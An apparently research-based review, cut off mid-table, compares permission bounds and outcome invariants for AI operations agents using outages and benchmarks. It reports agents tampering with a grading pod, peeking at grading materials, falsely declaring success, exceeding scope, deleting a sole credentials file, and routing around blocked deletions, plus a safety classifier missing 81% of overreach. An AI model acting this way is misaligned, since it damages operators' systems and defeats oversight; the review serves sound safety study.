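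In all five outages, the person or program had a valid permission for the harmful action. This doesn't show that permission bounds are weak, because a list of outages leaves out the cases where a permission bound or an invariant prevented one.

Companies sometimes describe failures they contained. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the Meta software that assigns programs to machines. The bug shut down programs that were running, including one that the software needed, so engineers could not reverse the change in the usual way. But Meta introduces changes in stages, and this one had reached only one datacenter. Engineers sent users elsewhere, and most users had only a short outage. The limit on how far a change could spread helped even though nobody had predicted the bug.

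We cannot estimate from five selected cases what share of outages either kind of bound would have stopped, but the cases do show what a useful rule would have looked like. In the S3 and Facebook outages, the operators could not simply ban the command, so a useful permission would have limited how much the command could affect or in how many places.

| Outage | Did the actor have permission? | Narrower permission that would probably have stopped it | Invariant that would have stopped it | Could someone have written them beforehand? |
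|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | Yes, and the job required it | Remove only a few servers at a time, in one part of S3 | Every part of S3 keeps its minimum capacity | Yes, both. AWS added the invariant afterwards |
| Facebook, 2021 | Yes | Change one section of the backbone at a time | Every datacenter keeps a path to the others | Yes, both. Facebook had a check, but it contained a bug |
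| Amazon DynamoDB, 2025 | Yes, for every step | Possibly a ban on deleting recent plans | The DNS record is never empty | The invariant, yes. The permission is obvious mainly in hindsight |
| AWS Cost Explorer, 2025 | Yes, through a role broader than AWS expected | Change the service but do not delete its live environment | The old environment runs until its replacement passes tests | Yes, both |
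| PocketOS, 2026 | The token allowed it, but PocketOS did not intend it | Change web addresses and nothing else | A recent backup remains restorable after any deletion | Railway could have enforced the invariant. PocketOS depended on Railway to offer the permission |

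## What do tests of AI operations agents show?

Five outages are too few to show how often agents fail in each way. Researchers can measure this in tests by breaking the same system in the same way many times. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 such trials in *Incident-Arena* and graded whether each repair restored the service, lasted, and stayed within its allowed scope.

### Twenty broken systems

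Incident-Arena has 20 tasks. Each starts a complete application on a fresh Kubernetes cluster, sends it steady traffic and introduces one to three faults. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat service modeled on Slack, six use the business software Frappe ERP, and one uses the online shop software Saleor. The agent has an hour to find the faults, repair them and declare the job done.

The agents worked under enforced permissions, at one of three levels:

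- **Confined:** a few tools for diagnosis and repair, with no command line inside the application.
- **Shell-visible:** a command line in selected pods, mostly without permission to change files.
- **Build-capable:** access to source code, which the agent can edit to rebuild one service.

Each task came with a single level, so the results cannot show whether tighter permissions would have helped or hindered the same repair.

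After the agent stopped, software ran two tests on its repair, which Fu and colleagues call gates. A trial had to pass both. The outcome gate sent fresh traffic for three minutes and compared the service's speed, errors and completed requests with those of a healthy system. The safety gate restarted the service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair lasted. It also checked that protected data were intact and that the agent had changed only what the task allowed.

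An agent could still change a setting that its access level allowed but the task's permitted list did not, and no software undid a bad repair. The results therefore show only what an enforced bound could have caught.

Fu and colleagues tested ten models from five companies. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 64.3%, at its second-highest reasoning setting. Across all settings, it passed an average of 59% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the two weakest models passed 26%. More reasoning helped only slightly. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled.

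### What a bound could have caught

Fu and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Many trials failed in several ways, so these counts overlap:

| What went wrong | Trials | Could a permission bound have caught it? | Could an outcome bound have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed something off the permitted list | 448 | Yes, if the operator had the list beforehand | Only if the change visibly harmed the system |
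| The fault or its damage remained | 809 | No | Yes, with a test for that fault or damage |
| The repair did not last | 782 | No | Yes, by restarting the service and testing again |
| The agent declared success too early | 756 | No | Yes, by measuring the service for longer |

The totals are approximate. Fu and colleagues sort 1,948 failures, but their main results give 1,139 passes, which would leave 1,861.

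Most failures in the table's last three rows are unfinished repairs rather than new damage, so the table supports outcome bounds less than it seems to. An agent that leaves a fault in place has not made the system worse, so STRATUS's rule against raising the severity score would have allowed these failures. To catch them, software must test whether the service has recovered. The test would not complete the repair, but it would show the operator that the job is unfinished.

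The permitted list has a different weakness, which is that an operator has to write it without knowing which faults will occur. Fu and colleagues have detailed records for 439 of the trials in which an agent made a change the list didn't permit. In 261 the agent changed a different part of the system from the one at fault, in 70 it changed a neighboring setting, in 51 it changed protected settings of the database server, and in 57 it changed the right setting by too much. A permission bound could have refused all of these changes, but the people who wrote the lists knew which faults they had planted. An operator writing one list for every possible incident would have to include many settings that a given repair doesn't need. The protected database settings are probably the easiest to forbid in advance.

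### Correct repairs that still failed

The agent made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 672 of these trials failed. In 340 of the failed trials, the agent failed only the outcome gate. Often it had stopped before a backlog had cleared or had left duplicate records that the fault had created. Another 329 failed a safety check, including 145 in which the agent had moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe and 38 in which it had set the database connection limit correctly and then raised it too far.

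Neither gate can replace the other. Of the 3,000 trials, 990 passed one gate but failed the other, and 246 did the reverse, so dropping either gate would have let through at least 246 bad repairs.

However, the two gates do not correspond to the two kinds of bound. The safety gate's limit on scope works like a permission bound, but its tests of data and lasting repairs concern the system's state, so not all 329 safety failures are evidence for permission bounds. The agents that moved the maintenance job needed permission to do so, and that permission would also have allowed the unsafe times unless someone had listed the safe ones.

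The Saleor task is the closest to the online shop in the worked example. Its fault was in the database's configuration. Agents made the full repair in about 140 of 150 trials but passed only 51 trials, so an operator who checked only for the repair would have greatly overestimated how often they succeeded.

Agents that kept making changes after a full repair passed 53.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for agents that made no further changes. Harder repairs may explain part of this gap. Still, it suggests a way to combine permission-based and outcome-based bounds. Software could withdraw the agent's permission to make changes once the service has stayed healthy for long enough.

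The length of that wait matters because software that takes a single reading right after a repair could mistake a momentary recovery for a lasting one. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had a hidden program reintroduce one fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials the agent reported success, each time after a test happened to work in the gap before the fault returned. All 11 of those trials failed the outcome checks.

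In an earlier version of the tasks, an agent's authority also exceeded its permissions. Claude Opus 5 sent a disguised program to the pod that graded its work, and the pod ran it automatically. Fu and colleagues blame this on having built the environment poorly, for example by leaving out instructions on how to submit a repair.

### Recovery can hide a bad repair

Some tests grade only whether the system recovers. SREGym, by Clark and colleagues, lets agents use any kubectl command and counts a repair as successful if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. This measures whether agents can fix faults, but it may also credit repairs that break something the test doesn't check.

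*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery and safety separately. It tests six general models and two specialized database agents built on GPT-5.5 on 106 problems created in live PostgreSQL databases. The agents achieved the required outcome in 19.6% of 848 runs and did so within the safety rules in 12.4%, so more than a third of the apparent successes broke a safety rule.

The best automated system repaired 17.9% of the problems safely, while human database administrators repaired 93.4%. The human result shows that the rules allowed a safe repair in nearly every case. Companies have released stronger models since the test appeared in July 2026, so the gap is probably smaller now.

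### Dangerous commands and bad states

A list of forbidden commands catches only harm that is recognizable from a command. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) compared the commands that agents ran with the condition in which the agents left the system. It tested 18 combinations of models and coding tools on 12 tasks, such as recovering a hung database server, and each combination attempted each task three times. The agents had root access, which allows almost any command on a machine. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

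A language model reviewed the logs after the trials. Gao and colleagues report that 27 of the 16,511 commands were risky. Of these, 22 were attempts to look at the test's grading materials. The other five threatened the infrastructure. Three destroyed files, including a live copy of a database's data, and two turned off a Linux security feature across a group of machines. The review was incomplete, so it may have missed other risky commands.

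Tests of the resulting systems found far more problems. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks, so the last result is weak evidence about operations work in general. Still, banning dangerous commands would not have made the agents finish the cleanup.

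Some commands that look harmless can also do damage. In one task, a database had stopped working, and recovering it required its log of recent changes. Agents opened the database to inspect it before copying the log, and opening it can make the database software discard the log's contents. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. A permission bound that treated opening a database as reading would have allowed it. An operator could prevent the loss by giving the agent copies of the database and its log instead of the originals.

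State checks have gaps too, since a service can work perfectly with its security feature turned off.

### When the instruction is unclear

Both kinds of bound are harder to use when the agent does not know which object the operator means. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and coding tool on 69 routine tasks, such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. Each task had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and the agents could act without asking for approval.

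The agents overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. They changed the wrong object, changed more than the task required, or both. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%, because in many runs the agents asked a question or stopped without acting.

The wording of the target had the largest effect. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction named one exact object, but only 8.6% of the time with the vaguest targets. The possible damage had almost no effect on how often agents acted, which was 65.5% of runs with low-risk wording and 64.0% with high-risk wording.

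Agents exceeded the allowed scope most often when they worked on controls that several services share. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic, and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The highest rate for any other kind of task was 37.6%. Changing a shared control can affect services not named in the instruction.

Suppose the shop's operator lets the agent delete database copies and asks it to remove "the old copy", but either of the two copies could fit that description. The permission covers both. The invariant requires only that the primary and one copy remain, so it rules out deleting both copies but not deleting the wrong one. The agent needs to ask the operator which copy to delete.

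### Has anyone compared the two bounds directly?

None of these experiments ran the same repair tasks under an enforced permission bound and then under an enforced outcome bound. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) comes closest, since it tested permissions and backups against the same mistakes.

In one part of the study, scripts rather than an AI model made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table. On the three database programs that have user accounts, 53 combinations of mistake and program destroyed protected data that could not be recovered without a backup. A least-privilege role based on the database makers' advice prevented 29 of the 53. It stopped every deletion of a whole table but only a quarter of the mass deletions of rows, because an ordinary application needs permission to delete rows. Restoring a backup recovered the data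 in all 53.

This comparison favors the backups because nobody had added legitimate data between the backup and the mistake, so restoring the backup erased no new work. It also tested only recovery, since no software checked an invariant or decided when to restore.

In another part of their study, Kaya and colleagues had small AI models work on live databases. The least-privilege role cut the share of trials that lost original records from 11.1% to zero on Valkey, a fast data store, but the share stayed at 4.9% on PostgreSQL. When the role blocked a command to empty or delete a table, agents sometimes deleted the table's rows instead, as they did in 8 of 36 matched trials of one task on MySQL, another database program. The researchers did not test backups in this part.

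Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared different checks on the same actions. Three small models proposed 3,456 actions, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. The researchers replayed each proposal while changing the system just before the action took effect. Without any check, 39.3% of the proposals led to unsafe changes. A full check of both authorization and the system's state reduced this to zero for the hazards it covered. Removing only the authorization condition from the full check raised the rate to 8.0%, and removing only the main condition on the system's state raised it to 6.4%.

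Each condition therefore caught problems that the other missed, although the percentages depend on the mix of hazards the researchers chose. The researchers also tried five hazards that the full check did not cover, and all five got through.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the wording of a refusal affects whether an agent retries an unsafe action. Agents that learned only that something had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the system's state, retried after 48.2% of refusals. Agents that learned which condition had failed and its current value retried after 1.6%. An enforced bound that gives agents a specific reason for each refusal might therefore prevent some of the workarounds that Kaya and colleagues saw.

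A stricter outcome bound compares everything a command changed with a list of approved changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system that does this before the changes become permanent. For example, if an application approves marking an invoice as paid but the database also creates a notification automatically, the system rejects the result because nobody approved the notification, even though the command was allowed. On 206 business tasks, the system accepted every correct run and stopped all the incorrect results tested. But someone must specify the approved changes first, so, like PAuth, it is better suited to making a payment than to repairing an unknown fault.

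A direct comparison could reuse Incident-Arena's tasks, because they have known repairs and start from fresh clusters. Each agent would attempt every task under four conditions:

1. A broad credential with no further limits.
2. An enforced permission bound.
3. An enforced outcome bound, with only the permission limits needed to stop the agent from bypassing it.
4. Both bounds together.

Experienced operators would write the bounds, spending equal time on each kind. They would know the applications but not the faults, because otherwise the permitted actions could reveal the repair. The researchers would record successful repairs, the worst state reached during each trial, the harmless changes each bound blocked, and the time people spent on each bound. They should also add tasks in which an agent might copy customer data to an outside server, since outcome bounds can miss such leaks.

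The experiment would need 1,600 trials, with two models and ten attempts at each task under each condition. The model fees would total about $4,200 at the average costs that Fu and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the operators' time would probably cost more.

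## How does each kind of bound break when systems and tasks change?

Operators write bounds in advance, so they will inevitably leave things out. If they forget to grant a permission, the agent's command fails and somebody sees the error. A missing invariant instead lets a harmful change through, and people may not notice until they need whatever it destroyed.

An example in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) shows how easily the second mistake can go unnoticed. Researchers casually asked four coding agents to clean up a folder of five files. Two of the files were trash, and another held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. Checking that the trash was gone could not have caught this, and no other rule protected the file.

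### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder explained this difference in 1975 as the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they said E. Glaser had proposed in 1965. A system that follows it refuses every request unless a rule allows it. They reasoned that designers of a large system will inevitably give some objects too little thought. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which people quickly detect, while a mistake in a list of bans tends to let a request through, a failure that "may go unnoticed in normal use".

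The principle concerns what happens when no rule applies, so it doesn't always favor permission bounds. A permission bound made only of bans, such as STRATUS's list of forbidden commands, allows any action its author forgot to ban. An outcome bound can also refuse by default, as Zhang and colleagues' database system does by rejecting every change that nobody approved.

Refusing by default can do damage during an outage. When the shop receives 800 requests a second and yesterday's release makes 3% of them fail, 24 requests fail every second. If the agent may not roll back the release and the operator takes half an hour to respond, 43,200 requests fail in that time. Saltzer and Schroeder listed denial of use as a kind of security violation, although they had intruders in mind. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by their wrongful refusals as well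 as by the attacks they prevent.

A missing permission can also go unnoticed until the agent tries to use it. The shop may go months without needing to roll back a release, then discover during an outage that the agent can't. A practice rollback would reveal the problem earlier.

Surplus permissions are harder to find than missing ones because they cause no errors. PocketOS's token could do its intended job, but it also gave the agent the power to delete a database. If staff respond to a refusal by granting far more access than the job needs, the errors stop, but the surplus access may go unnoticed for years.

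### Permissions written before anyone understands the fault

An operator could ask a language model to work out the permissions once the task is known. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks. A model reads the instruction, looks at the files on the machine, and decides which ones the agent may read, change or run. The researchers compared the model's permissions with ones that people had reviewed. They also tested whether the agent could finish its task under the model's permissions, and whether an attack could succeed.

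Leading models often wrote policies that left out files a later step needed and also granted access to files no step used, including sensitive ones. An operator therefore can't fix such a policy just by making it stricter or looser. More reasoning didn't solve the problem. It made some models more consistent in granting too much access and others more consistent in granting too little.

Yan and colleagues had more success when they split the job into two steps. The model first simulated carrying out the task and listed everything it might need, then checked whether the task justified each item. This reduced successful attacks on every model tested and, for models that tended to grant too little access, raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%. But simulating the steps is much harder when the task is to diagnose a problem, because the later steps depend on the results of the earlier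 ones.

Another approach is to train the agent to use less authority. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, penalizing it for using more authority than each task required. On new tasks from the same simulated environment, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They then tested the model on the 544 scenarios that Yang and colleagues had used to study the choice of stronger tools. It overreached in 45.0% of them, compared with 45.2% before training. Further training on tasks modeled on those scenarios lowered the rate to 38.1%. Because the training carried over poorly to an unfamiliar kind of task, Tu and Tu recommend keeping enforced permissions as well.

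### What happens when the permissions do not fit

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work agents lose under restrictions that nobody wrote for the task. They tested 12 combinations of model and coding tool on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include compiling programs and setting up servers. Each combination attempted each task three times at each of three levels. These are the averages across the 12 combinations:

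| Level | What the agent could do | Average success | Average loss, with the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anything, with full administrator rights | 73.7% | None |
| Ordinary user | Anything that needs no administrator rights | 61.4% | 12.3 points (9.0 to 15.3) |
| Strictest | As an ordinary user, reach 205 approved web domains and write to a few folders | 59.4% | 14.3 points (7.1 to 18.3) |

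Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. Some combinations did slightly better at the strictest level than at the ordinary-user level, but each task was attempted only three times, so differences this small may be chance.

About half the loss at the strictest level came from seven tasks that the restrictions made impossible. Some of these required the agent to install a program in a folder it could not change. The other 82 tasks could still be solved. In 50 of them, Terminal-Bench's own reference solution worked under the restrictions, and average success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. In the remaining 32, the restrictions blocked the reference solution but left another way to do the task, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

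One of the 32 tasks involved setting up a web server that publishes code. The reference solution installs system software, creates a user account and runs a login service as administrator. The researchers showed that an ordinary user could build an equivalent, but the agents' success rate fell from 58.3% to 19.4%.

Agents rarely gave up when the system refused a command. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. An early stop is often the best of these failures for an operator, who can take over the problem while there is still time to act.

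Workarounds also left some tasks incomplete. In one statistics task, agents could not install the required software in the usual place, so they put it in their own folders. The statistical results were correct in 34 of the 36 runs, but every run failed because a new session could not find the software. At the shop, a similar workaround might keep the checkout running only until its next restart.

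The researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents encountered them as ordinary system errors. A clear explanation of each refusal might have reduced the losses. The study measures the losses the restrictions caused but not the harm they prevented, and most of its tasks are programming rather than operations work. But its restrictions were fixed, like permissions an operator writes without knowing what will fail next, and the results show that the losses depend heavily on whether the permissions happen to allow the usual repair.

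### Renamed resources, new services and old tokens

A permission can also stop matching a task that hasn't changed, as when the shop moves its checkout to a new namespace. The agent then gets an error the next time it tries to scale the checkout. But if another team later reuses the old namespace's name, the old permission will cover that team's services without causing an error.

New services raise a similar problem. The agent is allowed to scale any service in the shop's namespace down to three replicas. If the shop adds a fraud-checking service that needs eight, the agent could scale that down to three as well. The operator could list services by name instead, but then the agent could not scale the new service until someone updated the list.

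Matching on identity can also be too strict. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a system that rechecks an agent's authorization just before an action takes effect. An early version required the authorization to keep the same internal identifier, so it blocked valid actions when another program replaced an authorization with an equivalent one under a new identifier. Shu changed the check to compare what each authorization allows.

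Old tokens create the reverse problem, in which an agent keeps access after the operator has withdrawn it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be skeptical of any system that remembers the result of an authority check, because someone must update that result whenever authority changes. Suppose the shop's agent holds a token that lasts an hour, and the operator withdraws a permission after ten minutes. If the cluster accepts the token without checking the current policy, the agent keeps that permission for another 50 minutes.

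*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents get a new short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. This closes most of the gap, but the agent can't repair anything if the outage has also disabled the service that issues credentials. Withdrawing access suddenly can also cause problems, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out. If the operator cancels the agent's access while the agent is replacing the checkout's replicas, the shop may end up running a mixture of two releases.

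In Shu's simulated tests, a check made only at approval let through all 4,403 actions that lost their authorization before they ran. Checking again just before each action ran stopped all of them and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions. However, a quarter of a separate set of 2,560 attacks written by other researchers succeeded, because some of them broke conditions that Shu's system did not read. A condition missing from the check allowed harm without raising an error, as a forgotten invariant does.

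### When the measurement looks healthy but the service is not

An outcome bound depends on a measurement, which can stop reflecting what the operator cares about. Suppose a new release halves the load each of the shop's replicas can handle. A capacity rule based on the old figure of 100 requests a second per replica would still accept six replicas for a load of 480 requests a second, although they can now serve only 300. The operator can avoid this by having software measure each replica's capacity after every release.

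An agent can also improve a measurement without improving the service. Suppose all the failing requests at the shop are payments with one brand of card. If the agent removes that brand from the payment page, the error rate drops below 1% and every invariant holds, but customers with that card can no longer buy anything. The agent might do this without intending to cheat, since removing a broken option is sometimes a sensible temporary repair.

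Davidovich and colleagues found a check that passed even though the agent had done none of the work. One task asked agents to download a dataset and count its tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. The strictest restrictions blocked the download, but in 13 runs agents still submitted the correct number, perhaps because it was in a model's training data. The grading software checked only the number, so it accepted these answers. STRATUS's tests had a similar flaw, because restarting a program could make an injected fault disappear without a real repair.

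The software that performs the check can fail too, as Facebook's audit tool did. An operator can test a check by proposing a harmful change on a practice system and confirming that the software rejects it.

### When the reading goes out of date

A correct reading can become wrong before the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines this as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, whether an attacker or an ordinary program causes the change. At the shop, software might confirm that copy A of the order database is running and then let the agent restart copy B. If copy A fails between the check and the restart, the shop briefly has no working copy.

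Language models lengthen the gap because they may spend seconds or minutes reasoning between reading and acting. The defenses in *Mind the Gap* included watching for changes and combining the check and the action in one tool. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these defenses together reduced the share of agent runs with flaws from this gap only from 12% to 8%.

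Zheng and colleagues tested stricter remedies on a PostgreSQL database, again changing the data at the worst possible moment. The change made the operation unsafe in only some of the trials. When software checked the data and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

Three other methods made the check and the write a single step. All three prevented every unsafe write in these trials, but they differed greatly in how much harmless work they blocked:

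| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless cases blocked | Operations completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing anywhere has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record itself has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions that make the operation safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The last method is the best if someone has listed all the conditions. The first two don't need such a list, so they can stop some dangers that nobody thought of, but on a busy system they would block much of the agent's work.

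The second method also needs software to track which version of the record the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues let the models supply the version number themselves, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been given in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the changed record's version, so the unsafe write went through.

The capacity rule still needs a margin for sudden rises in load, because the shop can't keep customer traffic constant during a check and the action that follows, the way a database can lock a record while it checks and writes.

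### When two acceptable changes conflict

Two agents can break an invariant together even though each checks it. Suppose one agent is about to restart copy A of the shop's database and another is about to restart copy B. Each sees that the other copy is running, so each restart looks safe. If both go ahead at once, no copy is running. Database researchers call this write skew. *Tracking State Footprints* gives a programming example in which one agent deletes a definition because nothing uses it, while another adds code that uses it. The edits are in different files and merge without warning, but the program is broken.

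Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, observed a similar failure on a live Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty version of its program and restore the correct one. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of customers' requests, by copying whatever version one of those services was running:

1. Agent A listed the services that needed repair. The canary did not exist yet.
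2. Agent B read the service's current version, which was the faulty one.
3. Agent B created the canary with the faulty version.
4. Agent A repaired the services on its list.

Both agents reported success. Agent A's final check showed the canary, but the agent decided it was outside the task. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the correct version.

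Separate permissions would not have prevented this, because the agents already changed different objects. An invariant could have helped, but only if it blocked the canary rather than the repair. Software enforcing the rule that no more services may run the faulty version would have stopped agent B from creating the canary. If the rule were instead that a canary must match the live service, the software would have allowed the canary and then blocked agent A's repair, because the repair made the two differ.

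The simplest protection is to let one agent work at a time, as STRATUS does, but this loses the benefit of having several agents. Lyu and colleagues tried the standard alternative from databases, in which each agent locks whatever it reads until it finishes. On ten sets of conflicting tasks, agents using locks were only 1.04 times as fast as agents run in turn, because they spent so long waiting for each other. Agents with no coordination passed only 13% of trials.

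CoAgent tells an agent when another agent has changed something it read. The agent then decides whether its plan still works and repairs the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, and the success rates were within 5% of each other. However, CoAgent's guarantee holds only if the agents judge each change correctly, and in 5% of trials a cheaper model misjudged whether a notice mattered. CoAgent therefore coordinates agents well but does not bound them, since a bound must hold even when an agent's reasoning is wrong.

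### When the harm appears after the check

The faulty canary had no running replicas at first, so it would have raised no alarm until customers' requests reached it. Problems with the shop's backups can also go undetected at first. Suppose the agent turns off the nightly backup job at noon to relieve a slow database. The latest backup is nine hours old, so the rule that it must be under 24 hours old will hold for another 15 hours. Tests of the invariants run right after the change will pass.

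An operator can protect a process as well as its result, for example with a rule that a backup job must stay switched on, but this requires knowing which processes matter. A more general approach is to watch the system for longer after each change. The drawback is that problems found later are harder to undo, because other people and programs may have built on the agent's change by then.

### When the rule is already broken

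A strict rule can block a repair when the invariant is already broken. Suppose a sale raises the shop's load to 1,100 requests a second. The shop then needs capacity for 1,375, but its 12 replicas can handle only 1,200. If the agent proposes adding one replica, the rule rejects the change, even though it would help, because 13 replicas can handle only 1,300. The rule would accept adding two at once, because 14 can handle 1,400.

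The operator can amend the rule so that, while capacity is below the requirement, a change may not reduce capacity further. The software treated the error rate the same way during the shop's rollback. Under the amended rule, the agent can add the thirteenth replica and then the fourteenth.

The amended rule also lets the agent leave the shop short of capacity. The agent could keep 12 replicas for the whole sale, or spend the afternoon changing other settings, without reducing capacity further. The operator can add a deadline, after which the software alerts a person if the shop is still short of capacity.

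"Worse" also needs an exact definition, because the load keeps changing. At the start of the incident, capacity is 1,200 and the load is 1,100, a ratio of about 1.09. Suppose the load then falls to 1,000. The requirement is now 1,250, so 12 replicas are still too few. But if the agent removes one, the remaining 11 can handle 1.10 times the load, and software that compares this ratio with the original 1.09 would approve the removal. The software should instead compare capacity with and without the change at the same load, which shows a fall from 1,200 to 1,100.

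The amended rule can still block a repair that must temporarily make things worse. If the shop also needs to roll back a faulty release during the sale, stopping one of the 12 replicas to replace it reduces capacity to 1,100. If the cluster has room for an extra replica, the agent can start each replacement before stopping the old replica. The software must then check the two steps together, because stopping the old replica, considered alone, reduces capacity from 1,300 to 1,200.

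If there is no room, the operator needs an exception, such as letting capacity fall as low as the current load for up to ten minutes during a rollback. The agent can then replace one replica at a time, but the shop has no spare capacity while each replacement starts. If another replica fails during that time, some customers will not be able to check out.

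## How much work does each kind of bound make for operators?

The shop's capacity rule now has an exception for repairs, a deadline and an exact definition of "worse", and someone has to write and test each of them. Operators have to write a bound, keep it current as the system changes, and deal with whatever it blocks. Loosening the bound usually reduces all three kinds of work immediately, so operators have a constant reason to grant too much.

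### Narrow permissions rarely last

Parkinson and colleagues use two figures to show how rarely companies achieve least privilege. Identities use 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of GitHub workflows have more permissions than they need. Both figures are real but need some explanation.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* draws on more than 500 risk assessments of companies' cloud systems. More than half of all identities, meaning people or programs with accounts, could do anything to any resource. Programs outnumbered people ten to one. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* reported that 2% of permissions were in use.

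Microsoft, which was selling software that finds unused permissions, described least privilege as "nearly impossible to do manually" at this scale. Over 60% of the identities in the 2023 report had done nothing for 90 days, so abandoned accounts may explain part of the gap. Some unused permissions are also necessary. If the shop's agent rolls back a release twice a year, a 90-day review will usually list its rollback permission as unused. Microsoft's advice to match permissions to past activity therefore suits a nightly cost report better than incident work.

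The second figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). A workflow is an automated job, such as testing each new version of a program. The paper analyzed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% of the workflows could change the repository when they should only have been able to read it. This figure covers a single choice between two broad options, so it doesn't show how well people manage long lists of permissions. But if almost nobody picks the narrower option, people are unlikely to manage longer lists any better.

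Keeping permissions current is a growing job too. Microsoft counted 51,000 different cloud permissions in 2023, 22% more than the year before.

Operators often loosen narrow permissions after a refusal. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, studied what administrators did when a system wrongly refused a legitimate user. In 38.1% of cases the fix introduced a security misconfiguration, and many of these came from trial and error. The study predates AI agents, but an operator whose agent is blocked during an outage faces the same temptation to try changes until one works.

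Software can make it easier to change access rules carefully. *Multiview*, a 2023 tool, tries different changes, keeps each grant as small as it can, and shows the administrator what else each change would allow.

### Asking a person to approve each command

An operator who can't predict what a repair will need can have the agent ask for permission. Anthropic's Claude Code long worked this way by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave the figure as 97%.

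A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely, although people also reject plans for reasons other than danger. Many users had found ways to avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approve commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

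Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which uses a second language model as a classifier to decide whether each risky command may run. To compare it with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

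The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The design also probably made people look worse than a shop's operator would, since the testers worked in a test environment and had no live customers to lose. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is a problem for any operator who plans to approve every command.

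Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

### Why the same classifier missed 81% in another test

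In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in April. They gave 128 operations requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, asking it to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services and clear out stored files. Each request had an exact answer key, but the wording was often loose and the wrong targets closely resembled the right ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also held other people's jobs with similar names.

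The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0%.

| Test of auto mode | Unsafe actions tested | Share stopped |
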